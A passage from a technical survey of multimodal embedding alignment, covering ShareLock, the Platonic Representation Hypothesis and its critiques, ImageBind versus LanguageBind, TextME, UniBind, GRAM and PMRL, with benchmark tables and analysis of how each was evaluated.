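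ShareLock is the practical version. It uses Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, replaces the linear layer with a four-layer network and trains on ordinary captions. Ruthardt and colleagues also trained their own LiT models with the same frozen image features and a trainable BERT:

| Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet (%) | ShareLock | LiT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 83,000 images | 36.9 | 21.4 | not reported |
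| CC3M, 2.8 million pairs | 54.5 | 46.8 | 16.0 |
| CC12M, 8.5 million pairs (12 million for CLIP) | 62.0 | 59.9 | 41.6 |

ShareLock's lead over LiT shrinks from 15.5 points to 2.1 as the number of image-caption pairs grows, so the frozen language model is most useful when captions are scarce. OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs, still scores higher, at 68.4%.

The advantage was much larger in other languages. ShareLock scored 38.7% with Chinese class names and 19.8% with Japanese ones, compared with 1.4% and 4.1% for OpenAI's CLIP. A LiT model trained on the same captions scored 0.2% in Chinese. Since LiT and ShareLock used the same image features, the difference must come from the text side. Llama-3 had learned from text in many languages, and the mapping ShareLock learned from mostly English captions carried over to Chinese.

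Language contributed a lot, but the image space was still the better reference. When the team used a four-layer network on the image side to map images into the language space, ImageNet accuracy fell from 54.5% to 22.4%. Adding trainable layers to both sides gave 43.7%. They suggest that language vectors contain details, such as syntax, that are irrelevant to an image and hard to predict from it. Mapping text into the image space is easier because the text encoder can discard the syntax.

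### Do separately trained models already agree?

ShareLock needs so little training that its two frozen models may have been similar to begin with. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that capable models of images and text are converging on the same statistical model of reality. If so, neither modality would be the anchor, and aligning them would mostly reveal a structure that both models had already learned.

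Their main measure compares neighbours. For each of n image-caption pairs, find the k images closest to the image and the k captions closest to the caption, each within its own model's space. The score is the share of pairs that appear in both lists:

score for pair i = |Nᵢ(image) ∩ Nᵢ(text)| / k

If three of the ten photographs nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions that are also among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption, that pair scores 0.3. The alignment between the two models is the average score over all pairs. The measure never compares an image vector with a text vector, so the models don't need a shared space. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10 neighbors, unrelated models would score about 0.01.

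On 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions, better language models aligned more closely with vision models. CLIP's image encoders aligned more closely with the language models than other vision models did, as expected from CLIP's training on captions. More detailed captions also increased the alignment.

Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for convergence in an idealised world where every event has exactly one image and one description. Two images then occur close together in time as often as their descriptions do. A contrastive learner that uses only images, and treats observations close in time as matching pairs, learns similarities equal to log [p(a|b) / p(a)] plus a constant, where a and b are images. CLIP's loss involves the same kind of ratio, but between an image and a text. A learner that uses only text would learn the same similarities as the image learner because the probabilities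 are the same.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument doesn't strictly apply to real captions, which leave things out. They expect the information that images and text share to set a limit on convergence. Their highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that indicates strong or weak alignment.

### How much of the agreement holds up?

Part of the reported convergence comes from how researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that models with wider vectors or more layers can appear more similar even when they have nothing in common. They corrected for this by shuffling the image-caption pairs and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the correlation between language ability and alignment fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall pattern of similarities,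 but stayed near 0.85 on a measure of shared neighbours. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement on neighbours. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so two models can agree just because the dataset holds few pictures of cars. In a larger dataset, the image model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of image-caption pairs from 1,024 to 15 million and kept the number of neighbours, k, at 10, the agreement score between image and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score between image and language models remained stable only when k grew with the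 dataset to cover the nearest 1%. This suggests that the shared structure consists mainly of broad categories.

Missing detail in the captions explains only some of the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues wrote machine captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that point, text and vision models agreed on how to rank all the distances between images only 51 to 58% as well as two vision models did.

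Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute the mismatch to the data and therefore don't expect scale to remove it. In one example from COCO, the captions of two photographs of small birds have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but the images have a cosine similarity of −0.06. They also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Every text embedding model put the right answer in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. However, the test puts vision models at a disadvantage because it includes countries and capitals, which photographs barely identify. Gideoni and colleagues also prove that no linear map can match the two spaces exactly if their analogies differ, but an inexact map can still be very useful, as ShareLock demonstrates.

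Other work suggests that some measurements underestimate the agreement. A single caption is a noisy description of a scene, and *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that this noise lowers the measured alignment and can change which language model appears most aligned. In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) found that averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image made it easier to predict one modality's vectors from the other's. Removing the images' foreground objects made this prediction substantially harder, while turning the images grey had no notable effect, so the shared structure seems to reflect what the images show.

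Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between language ability and alignment levels off for recent models, at least on reasoning tests. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered the link by using cleaner captions in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026). Across 21 language models, the correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia data and 0.66 on a dataset with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after they shortened those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. But they also used 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, so their result doesn't answer the objection that such agreement is coarse.

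In the same study, some separately trained image and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's two encoders. CLIP's loss does little to directly make its encoders' neighbours match. Models from the same modality scored around 0.5.

Scale may not be the best way to increase agreement between language and vision models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models can learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both modalities capture the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. Its 109-million-parameter text encoder aligned better with vision models than language models 660 times larger did, which suggests that next-word prediction is an inefficient way to learn a shared representation.

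Shared broad categories help explain why a small network can connect two frozen models, and why ShareLock can classify things that were never paired with a caption in its training data. They don't explain why mapping text into the image space worked so much better than the reverse. If the two spaces had the same structure throughout, the direction of the mapping should matter little.

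## What changes when every modality is aligned to text instead of images?

Several encoders can train to match the same frozen encoder. If audio, video and depth encoders all learn to match captions, users can compare a sound with a picture even though training never paired the two. ImageBind aligns the other modalities to images, and LanguageBind aligns them to text.

### A star of training pairs

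Six modalities can form 15 kinds of pair, but plentiful data exists for only a few of them. Web pages pair photographs with text, and videos pair pictures with sound, but hardly anyone has recorded thermal images together with motion-sensor readings. Star-shaped alignment gets around the missing combinations. Researchers choose one modality as the centre, train each of the others to match it, and use one contrastive loss per outer modality:

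L = Σₘ L(centre, m)

No term in the training loss compares two non-central modalities, so any similarity between a sound and a depth map has to come from the similarity of each to the central modality.

Aligning two modalities to the same centre guarantees very little about how well they align with each other. If two unit-length embeddings each have a cosine similarity of s with the same centre embedding, their cosine similarity with each other is at least 2s² − 1. This lower bound is 0.62 when s is 0.9, but −0.82 when s is 0.3. The modality gap tends to keep the cosine similarities of matching pairs well below 1, so whether the two modalities align depends mostly on what their encoders learn.

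### What the centre leaves out

Call a sound a, the video from the same clip b, and the clip's caption c. As with photographs, the loss rewards the audio encoder only for information that affects the ratio r(a, c) = p(c|a) / p(c), and the video encoder only for information that affects r(b, c). If sound and video had nothing in common beyond what the caption states, these ratios would also determine how well any sound matches any video:

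p(a, b) / [p(a) p(b)] = Σ_c p(c) r(a, c) r(b, c)

Usually they have more in common. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;C) + I(A;B | C)

The first term on the right is the information the sound shares with the caption. The second is the information the sound and video still share once the caption is known, and no loss in the star directly rewards the model for capturing it.

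Suppose two clips both have the caption "a dog barks in a garden". In one, a terrier gives two high yaps at the start, and in the other, a mastiff gives one deep bark near the end. Anyone could match the sounds to the videos by the dogs' sizes and when their mouths open. But the captions omit pitch and timing, so the audio-text and video-text losses on these two clips can't fall below log 2, whatever the encoders store. If the encoders leave out pitch and timing, matching a sound to its video is no better than chance. A contrastive loss between sound and video would reward storing these details, and could then approach zero.

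An encoder may keep such details anyway, since storing them barely increases the loss at a low temperature. But the audio encoder could represent pitch in one direction and the video encoder the dog's size in another, because no loss aligns the two.

Images leave out other things. A single frame can show the mastiff but not when it barks. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (Vyas, Chang et al., 2025) gives the example of an ambulance siren heard before the ambulance comes into view. A frame from that moment may contain no clue to the siren, but a caption can name it.

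*Anchors Aweigh! Sail for Optimal Unified Multi-Modal Representations* (Jeong, Namgung and colleagues, 2024) proves two results for a frozen centre. If the centre's embedding keeps all the information in its input, the outer encoders can capture everything they share with that input, but this guarantees nothing about what they share with each other. If the centre's embedding holds less than some amount of information about its input, every outer embedding shares less than that amount with the centre's embedding. The analysis treats minimising the contrastive loss as maximising mutual information, which is an idealisation, but the second result doesn't depend on it because an embedding can't share more information than it contains.

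A frozen text encoder can give nearly the same embedding to captions that describe different sounds. *Fusion Embedding* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) aligned audio to a frozen text space in which "a woman gives a speech" and "a man gives a speech" have a cosine similarity of 0.976, so two voices of clearly different pitch have almost the same target.

Preprocessing removes some information before the training loss is computed, and aligning to a different modality can't recover it. *SceneBind* (2026) notes that developers often mix audio down to one channel, which removes the difference between left and right.

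### ImageBind

In *ImageBind*, Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues (2023) aligned text, audio, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings to images. They started with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on billions of image-text pairs, and froze its image and text encoders. They then trained a new encoder for each of the other four modalities to match the frozen image embeddings. For audio, they used about 2 million videos from the AudioSet dataset, pairing two seconds of sound with two frames from the same moment. They had only about 5,000 image-depth pairs and 12,025 image-thermal pairs, so they repeated these dozens of times.

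None of the four new encoders trained on text, yet the model could classify their inputs by comparing them with class names. On ESC-50, a benchmark of everyday sounds in 50 classes, it scored 66.9%. On NYU-D, which has depth maps of indoor scenes in ten classes, it scored 54.0%. OpenCLIP scored 41.9% when given the depth maps as greyscale images.

The second result by Jeong and colleagues suggests that the quality of the central encoder mattered. Replacing a mid-sized image encoder with the largest one, without changing the size of the other encoders, raised accuracy by about 7% on depth and 4% on audio.

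Text still played a large part in this image-centred design, because OpenCLIP's image encoder had learned from captions, which may have affected which features it captured. To test other image encoders, Girdhar and colleagues froze DINO, which had been trained on images alone, and trained text, audio and depth encoders to match it. This version scored 48.8% on NYU-D, slightly above the 48.0% of a version built on an encoder trained with ImageNet labels. An image encoder can evidently link depth to words even if it never learned from captions, as long as a text encoder is trained to match it.

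### LanguageBind, step by step

Most people who use these models search or classify with words, but ImageBind connects words to sounds only through images. *LanguageBind* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2023) aligns the other modalities directly to text to avoid this intermediate step.

1. Take OpenCLIP's text encoder and freeze it.
2. Start an encoder for each other modality from the weights of OpenCLIP's image encoder, a transformer with 24 layers. Depth maps and infrared images have one channel, so copy it three times to imitate a colour image. Turn each sound into a ten-second spectrogram, which shows its frequencies over time, and treat that as an image too.
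3. Cut the input into patches and hide some of them from the encoder. The team hid half the patches for depth and infrared and 30% for video and audio.
4. Adjust the encoder with low-rank updates, a technique called LoRA.
5. Train each encoder with its own contrastive loss against the captions, in both directions.

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes

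W₀x + BAx

B has r columns and A has r rows, and training changes only these two matrices. The team used a rank r of 2 for depth and infrared, so a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix requires training 4,096 numbers instead of about a million. For video and audio they used a rank of 16, and they also trained some versions in which all the encoder's weights could change.

Hiding patches mainly saves computing time, but it also affected accuracy. On NYU-D, hiding half the patches gave 65.1% and hiding 70% gave 62.7%.

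### How direct are the training pairs?

No large collection of captioned depth maps or infrared images existed, so the team built one. Their dataset, VIDAL-10M, has 3 million text pairs each for video, depth and infrared, and 1 million for audio. They collected short videos and sounds from platforms such as YouTube Shorts and Freesound, using 100,000 search terms taken from the labels and captions of visual datasets.

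One model estimated the depth maps from video frames and another translated frames into infrared images, so neither came from sensors. Much of the text is also machine-written. An image captioner described the frames, a multimodal language model described the whole video using its title and hashtags, and ChatGPT then refined the result. *Leveraging Auxiliary Information in Text-to-Video Retrieval* also points out that video is central to generating the other modalities.

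This weakens the claim that LanguageBind aligns depth and infrared to language directly. The loss does compare a depth map D with a text T, but both come from the same video V. A model computed D from a frame of V, so the depth map contains nothing about the scene that the frame lacks, and

I(D;T) ≤ I(V;T)

The captioning models described the colour video without receiving the depth map. Images therefore link depth to text here too, but through how the data was made instead of through the loss. Audio is different because its sounds are real recordings.

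A real infrared camera can show a pedestrian whom a colour camera misses in the dark, but an infrared image generated from the colour frame can't. Even so, LanguageBind's infrared encoder works on real sensor images. On LLVIP, a dataset that pairs dark colour photographs of streets at night with infrared ones, adding the infrared image raised LanguageBind's accuracy from 62.4% to 79.3%.

The choice of text also changed the results. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of the model on different captions for the same inputs:

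| Accuracy (%) | Title and hashtags | Frame captions | Video captions | Video captions refined by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-D (depth) | 61.5 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| LLVIP (infrared) | 83.9 | 87.2 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| FLIR v1 (infrared) | 82.9 | 80.6 | 81.4 | 81.6 |

No caption source was best in every test. The paper's main comparison with ImageBind uses the highest figure in each row, which favors LanguageBind because it amounts to choosing the captions after seeing the test results.

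### Classifying with words

In that comparison, LanguageBind leads on every benchmark where both models have a score. The table also includes chance performance and OpenCLIP without further training.

| Accuracy (%) | Chance | OpenCLIP | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU-D (depth) | 10.0 | 45.4 | 54.0 | 65.1 |
| ESC-50 (audio) | 2.75 | not reported | 66.9 | 91.8 |
| VGGSound (audio) | 0.3 | not reported | 27.8 | 28.9 |
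| LLVIP (infrared) | 50.0 | 82.2 | 63.4 | 87.2 |

On LLVIP, an infrared classification test with only two classes, person and background, the text-centred LanguageBind beats ImageBind by 23.8 points. Most of that lead comes from ImageBind scoring below plain OpenCLIP, an image encoder with no infrared training. OpenCLIP reaches 82.2% by treating infrared images as ordinary pictures, and LanguageBind's training added 5 points to that.

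The gain on depth is more convincing, at 19.7 points above OpenCLIP. On sound, the lead is large on ESC-50 but very small on VGGSound, a set of YouTube clips in 309 classes, and it also depends on the test procedure. When Vyas and colleagues ran LanguageBind and ImageBind through the same evaluation pipeline, LanguageBind was still far ahead on ESC-50 (88.3% against 67.4%), but ImageBind was slightly ahead on VGGSound (28.2% against 26.0%), even though its audio encoder had never trained on text.

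### Finding a sound from a picture

ImageBind, however, did better than LanguageBind in tests that involved no text. Given an image, it ranked the matching sound first 36.9% of the time on AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events, compared with 10.6% for LanguageBind. On VGGSound, the figures were 28.7% and 10.0%. Both tests used a random tenth of the data.

Zhu and colleagues present LanguageBind's results as a success for emergent alignment, since it had never trained on image-audio pairs and ImageBind had. That is fair, but it also means that moving the centre from images to text gave up most of the ability to go from pictures to sounds. The retests by Vyas and colleagues show the same reversal:

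| Right clip ranked first (%) | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| Video to audio, AudioCaps | 51.3 | 9.1 |
| Video to audio, VGGSound | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| Text to audio, AudioCaps | 6.6 | 19.7 |
| Text to audio, Clotho | 3.9 | 13.3 |

AudioCaps takes its clips from AudioSet, which also supplied ImageBind's training videos, so the 51.3% may somewhat overstate ImageBind's performance. The same reversal appears on VGGSound, with lower scores.

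Vyas and colleagues blame the use of a single centre. They trained their model on audio-video, audio-text and video-text pairs, and it scored 88.3% on the first row and 45.8% on the third. But the model also trained on about 124 million clips in two stages and had a much larger audio encoder, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra kinds of pairs.

LanguageBind may also be a poor test of how well text works as a shared centre. Its paper describes one frozen text encoder, but Tonmoy and colleagues report that each modality's branch has its own fine-tuned copy and that these copies have diverged. If so, the modalities are aligned to several slightly different centres, and a sound and an image that both match "a dog barks" may be matching different vectors.

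Their own model avoids this. They froze a model that already placed text, images and video in one space, and trained a small 16.4-million-parameter network to connect a frozen audio encoder to it. The 484,372 training pairs contained only sounds and captions. When given a sound from a set of 696 VGGSound clips, the model ranked the right image in the top ten 41.8% of the time, compared with 1.4% by chance. ImageBind was still better at matching audio with images, the pair it had trained on, but the new model beat LanguageBind on audio-text, audio-image and image-text matching. Captions can carry a fair amount of information between sounds and pictures, and LanguageBind's low scores probably exaggerate how much is lost by using captions as the centre.

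LanguageBind found the right depth map for a photograph only 17.9% of the time on NYU-D, even though depth maps and photographs both show the layout of a scene and so should be easier to connect than sounds and photographs. Captions seldom include the position of every chair, and nothing else in the loss trained the encoders to represent layout in the same way.

### Centre, data or training pairs?

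The two models differ in far more than their centres.

| | ImageBind | LanguageBind |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen centre | OpenCLIP image encoder | OpenCLIP text encoder |
| Depth training data | about 5,000 pairs with images | 3 million generated maps with text |
| Infrared training data | 12,025 pairs with images | 3 million generated images with text |
| Audio training data | about 2 million pairs with video | 1 million pairs with text |
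| Length of each audio input | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Depth encoder | small, 12 layers | large, 24 layers, started from OpenCLIP |

LanguageBind had hundreds of times as many depth and infrared pairs as ImageBind, so its lead on those modalities is weak evidence for aligning to text instead of images. ImageBind's tiny depth dataset limited its results. Girdhar and colleagues got better depth results from a smaller depth encoder, and they suggest the larger one had too few pairs to learn from.

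The starting weights explain much of the infrared result. When Zhu and colleagues trained LanguageBind's infrared encoder from random weights, accuracy on LLVIP fell from 84.8% to 57.1%, below ImageBind. Doing the same with the audio encoder barely changed accuracy on ESC-50, which went from 87.4% to 86.8%. OpenCLIP's knowledge of ordinary pictures evidently transfers to infrared images but contributes little to classifying sounds.

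Audio is therefore the fairest comparison. ImageBind had more audio pairs than LanguageBind, so either training with text helped LanguageBind or its longer inputs and larger audio encoder did. An older model, AudioCLIP, gives a rough check. It was trained on AudioSet's sounds paired with their class names, while ImageBind was trained on the sounds paired with video. AudioCLIP scored 68.6% on ESC-50 and ImageBind 66.9%. The two models have different architectures, but AudioCLIP, which had text in its audio pairs, led by less than two points. LanguageBind's 25-point lead is probably due in good part to its richer descriptions and different encoder, as well as to the presence of text.

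Descriptions of sounds are often very short, which could limit any text-centred audio model. Koepke and colleagues compared separately trained language models with a video encoder and an audio encoder. Better language models matched the video encoder slightly more closely, but they matched the audio encoder no more closely than weaker ones did. The researchers suspect that short audio captions are the cause.

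The type of training pair has the clearest effect. Each model is better at the comparison it trained on, across two research teams and several datasets. But when every modality is aligned to a single central one, the choice of centre also determines the pairs, so choosing text as the centre means training on audio-text pairs and leaving out audio-image pairs. To measure any further effect of the centre itself, researchers would need to train the same audio encoder on clips with sound, pictures and captions, once against frozen image embeddings and once against frozen text embeddings. Neither the ImageBind nor the LanguageBind team ran that experiment.

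### Adding a modality with text alone

If text is the anchor, it may be possible to attach a new modality using only text data. *TextME* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with encoders that already have a partner text encoder, such as CLAP for audio, Uni3D for 3D shapes and MoleculeSTM for molecules. It attaches them to the embedding space of a language model, Qwen3-Embedding.

The method relies on the modality gap being roughly a constant shift. For each existing encoder pair, the team computes the average text embedding μ_text and the average embedding of the other modality, μ_modal, from about 5,000 samples of each. They then train a small network P on 100,000 descriptions t, so that

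P(E_text(t) − μ_text)

matches the language model's embedding of the same sentence. After training, they give the network a sound or a shape x instead, and compute

P(E_modal(x) − μ_modal)

If subtracting the averages really closes the gap, the network can't tell that its input is no longer a sentence.

"Text alone" describes only the last stage of training. The original encoders trained on text paired with sounds, shapes or molecules, and computing the averages requires samples of the modality. TextME joins existing two-modality spaces to a common one, but it can't create an audio encoder without audio-text pairs.

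On average, the new embeddings kept 74.5% of the original encoders' performance, with 89.2% on classification and 65.3% on retrieval. Subtracting the averages was essential for some modalities and useless for one:

| Score (%) | Original encoder | TextME without subtraction | TextME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D classification, ModelNet40 | 67.8 | 4.1 | 70.9 |
| Text-to-audio retrieval, AudioCaps | 22.5 | 8.7 | 15.4 |
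| Text-to-audio retrieval, Clotho | 16.9 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Text-to-molecule retrieval, DrugBank | 79.2 | 36.4 | 34.8 |

TextME works when the shift from text to the other modality is nearly the same for every example. Hong and colleagues measured the cosine between each example's shift and the average shift. The cosine was at least 0.96 for five of the six encoders but only 0.78 for the molecule encoder, where a single correction doesn't fit every example and slightly lowers the score.

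The shift should also be unrelated to what distinguishes one example from another, because otherwise removing it distorts the content. Encoders that met this condition more consistently kept more of their performance, with a correlation of −0.67 between inconsistency and the share of performance retained. That correlation is based on 33 test results from only six encoders, so it is weaker evidence than 33 independent results would provide.

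The sentences also have to describe the right kind of thing. Replacing descriptions of 3D objects with general English sentences cut accuracy on ModelNet40 from 70.9% to 12.1%. The best text space depended on the task. Using CLIP's text embeddings as the centre, instead of those from the language model, raised accuracy to 78.0% on ModelNet40 and from 77.3% to 86.7% on ESC-50, but lowered retrieval on Clotho from 7.8% to 6.6%.

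TextME can also compare modalities without having trained on pairs of them, though its accuracy varies. Given a 3D shape, it ranked the right image first 10.3% of the time, compared with 5.7% for Ex-MCR, which learns from paired data. Given a sound, it ranked the right image first only 1.1% of the time. LanguageBind and Ex-MCR scored 1.5% and 1.6% on the same test, so paired data hardly helped those two methods find images from sounds.

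## Can several modalities be aligned without a central one?

ImageBind and LanguageBind each align modalities through a single central one, which several later methods try to avoid. Some of these still have text at the centre. Others compare all the modalities with one another, but researchers have tested them mostly on text-based search and classification.

### UniBind's "modality-agnostic" centres

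Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBind*, object that an image-centred space favours images, and that a bare class name such as "airplane" is a poor summary of how varied airplanes look. Their method covers images, text, audio, video, thermal images, 3D point clouds and recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness. They call its alignment centres "modality-agnostic". It has four steps:

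1. Have language models (GPT-4 and LLaMA) write 1,000 descriptions of each category, and multimodal language models (BLIP-2 and LLaMA-Adapter) write a description of each item in the dataset.
2. Take the encoders of an existing model, such as PointBind, which adds point clouds to ImageBind's modalities. Freeze them all, and add one trainable linear layer to each encoder except the text encoder.
3. Train the linear layers with a contrastive loss that pulls each item's embedding toward the embedding of its own description and away from the descriptions of other items.
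4. To classify an input, find the 50 descriptions of each class that are closest to "A photo of a [category]". The class's score is the input's highest cosine similarity with any of the 50.

The centres are text embeddings from a frozen text encoder. Step 3 pulls every other modality toward fixed descriptions, much as LanguageBind does, so text is still the reference point in the strict sense. UniBind's main change is to give each class more text. BLIP-2 generated the thermal and event descriptions from matching colour photographs, so they contain nothing that only a thermal camera could reveal.

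Using the highest similarity instead of the average helps with unusual examples. A photograph of a helicopter in a hangar can match one description closely even if the other 49 describe helicopters in flight.

### Better alignment or better class descriptions?

The paper's abstract reports an average zero-shot gain of 6.36 percentage points, while the paper's gains for PointBind on 12 datasets average 6.27 points. Accuracy rose from 77.70% to 83.25% on ImageNet and from 41.73% to 62.56% on Urban-Sound, a set of city noises in ten classes. Without Urban-Sound, the average gain is just under 5 points.

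None of this gain comes from step 3. The appendix states that the team ran the zero-shot tests without training, and the scores are identical to those in an experiment that changes only the class descriptions. The results therefore show that better descriptions help an already aligned model, as CLIP's 80 templates did in 2021. They don't show whether aligning modalities to descriptions produces a better space.

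It's also unclear whether the tests are zero-shot in the usual sense. UniBind sorts its descriptions of individual items by category, which requires labels. According to the main text, only the category descriptions form the centres, but UniBind got its best results using both kinds. If the centres include item descriptions, UniBind is partly comparing each photograph with captions of labelled photographs from the same dataset. The paper doesn't specify whether those photographs came from the training or the test set. In the paper's own comparison, an earlier method that used only prompts from a language model reached 79.59% on ImageNet, a gain over the standard templates about a third as large as UniBind's.

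In the fine-tuning experiments, Lyu and colleagues trained the linear layers on each dataset, using either descriptions or class names as the text. Descriptions gave higher accuracy than class names on nine of the 11 datasets, with the largest gains on ImageNet (80.19% to 86.94%) and a dataset of 365 kinds of places (49.45% to 56.99%). But accuracy fell from 98.06% to 93.31% on UCF-101, which contains videos of human actions, and from 71.60% to 69.09% on Urban-Sound.

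Only one of the numerical tests in the UniBind paper, retrieval between event-camera recordings and images, uses no text in the query or the answer. Given an event recording, PointBind with an added event encoder ranked the matching image first 9.0% of the time before UniBind's training and 14.3% after it. Given an image, its accuracy in finding the matching recording barely changed (14.07% to 14.12%). With E-CLIP, a model designed for event data, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in both directions. Text probably still linked the two modalities in this test, because the description of each event recording came from its matching photograph.

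### GRAM and the volume between vectors

Cosine similarity compares only two vectors. Cicchetti, Grassucci and colleagues (2024), in *Gramian Multimodal Representation Learning and Alignment*, replace it with a measure for any number of vectors, which they call GRAM. It treats the embeddings as the edges of a slanted box that meet at one corner. If the edges point in nearly the same direction, the box is almost flat and its volume is close to zero. For vectors v₁ to vₖ of length one, the volume is

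Vol = √(det G), where Gᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ

With two vectors, this is the sine of the angle between them. With text T, video V and audio A, it gives

Vol² = 1 − (T·V)² − (T·A)² − (V·A)² + 2(T·V)(T·A)(V·A)

The volume is 1 when the three vectors are at right angles and 0.17 when all three cosines are 0.9. Unlike LanguageBind's loss, this formula includes V·A, the similarity between video and audio.

GRAM's contrastive loss uses −Vol/τ as the score, and it still needs an anchor, which is usually text. Half of the loss holds a clip's video and audio fixed and substitutes other captions, while the other half holds the caption fixed and substitutes the video and audio of other clips, always keeping each clip's video and audio together. *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* objects that GRAM therefore still depends on a predefined anchor for its negatives. Because the loss never combines one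 clip's video with another clip's audio, it does not directly train the model to tell whether a bark belongs to the terrier or the mastiff.

The half that swaps captions can even reward the model for separating video from audio. The volume of the box equals the area of its base times its height:

Vol = sin(angle between V and A) × h

where h is the distance from the tip of the text vector to the plane containing V and A. Swapping captions changes h but not the sine. Suppose h is 0.2 for the right caption and 0.9 for a wrong one. If the video and audio vectors are at right angles, the two volumes differ by 0.7. If they are nearly parallel, with a sine of 0.1, the volumes differ by only 0.07. At a temperature of 0.07, the right caption is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one in the first case and 2.7 times as probable in the second.

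The paper's measurements are consistent with this. GRAM training started from VAST, a billion-parameter model for video, audio, subtitles and text, and increased the distance between the average video and average audio embeddings from 0.96 to 1.17. Much of a modality gap can be a uniform shift, so this increase doesn't prove that videos became harder to pair with their matching sounds.

### How much does GRAM gain?

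Cicchetti and colleagues produced GRAM by training VAST for one more epoch on 150,000 clips with the new loss. They compared the two models on MSR-VTT, a benchmark of captioned videos. Using both video and audio, the original VAST ranked the right video first for 49.3% of captions, and GRAM did so for 54.2%. Adding subtitles and depth maps raised GRAM's score to 55.3%.

The team also trained models from scratch, which gives a cleaner comparison. Replacing separate text-video and text-audio losses with the volume loss raised text-to-video accuracy from 36.4% to 38.0% on MSR-VTT and from 23.6% to 30.0% on ActivityNet, which has longer videos. All the paper's retrieval and classification tests match text with other modalities, so they don't show whether GRAM helps match video with audio.

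*Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* retested GRAM, ranking results by ordinary cosine similarity, and GRAM's zero-shot lead over VAST on MSR-VTT shrank to one point (51.5% against 50.5%). Some of GRAM's advantage may therefore come from using several modalities together during the search, not from better embeddings. After fine-tuning on MSR-VTT, GRAM was 4.4 points behind VAST in the retest, whereas Cicchetti and colleagues had reported a lead of 7.4 points. VAST's score also differs by almost eight points between the two papers, so it's hard to trust either margin.

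### Singular values instead of volume

A box can have zero volume even if its edges point in very different directions. Its volume is zero whenever three edges lie in one plane or two edges coincide.

| Arrangement | T·V | T·A | V·A | Volume | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three vectors identical | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.73 |
| Text midway between video and audio | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.51 |
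| Text and video identical, audio at right angles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| All three at right angles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The first three arrangements score equally well on GRAM's measure. Once the text and video vectors coincide, moving the audio vector closer can't reduce the volume further.

*Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* proposes a method called PMRL to avoid this. It places the k embeddings of one example side by side in a matrix and computes the matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ, which measure how strongly the embeddings extend along k perpendicular directions. Their squares always add up to k, so σ₁ reaches its maximum, √k, only when all the vectors lie along one line. GRAM's volume is the product of the singular values, so it is zero as soon as one of them is. PMRL instead makes the largest one dominate:

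−log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) ]

With this loss alone, every example could have the same vector. To prevent that, a second loss pushes the leading directions of different examples apart. A third loss, with a small weight, extends image-text matching to more modalities.

PMRL doesn't set its leading direction in advance, but that direction isn't equally close to every modality. In the trained model, text and video contributed most, audio contributed somewhat less, and subtitles mostly followed the second direction. Text's large contribution may come from VAST, the model PMRL started from, which had already been trained to match captions with other inputs.

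On MSR-VTT, PMRL ranked the right video first for 54.5% of captions without fine-tuning, 4.0 points above VAST. After fine-tuning on that dataset, it scored 61.2%, 3.2 points below VAST. The paper also tested tasks without text queries. PMRL beat GRAM at finding the right sound for a video on all six datasets. After a little training on touch data, PMRL ranked the correct touch reading for a photograph first 17.7% of the time, compared with 10.2% for VAST and 0.5% for GRAM. With depth maps, the figures were 5.1%, 3.2% and 0%. On a dataset of brain scans with text about each patient, PMRL identified autism with 73.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for VAST and 60.6% for GRAM.

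Perfect alignment may not be the right goal, since each modality holds information that the others lack. When the team rewarded the two largest singular values instead of one, most retrieval scores fell slightly. But retrieval mostly tests what the modalities share, so it is a poor test of what alignment discards. PMRL also needs examples with all the modalities present, whereas ImageBind can learn from separate collections of pairs.

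### A centre that moves

Jeong and colleagues replace the frozen centre with an average. Their method, CentroBind, slightly alters each input of an example, encodes all M modalities and averages the embeddings:

a = (1/M) Σₗ fₗ(xₗ′)

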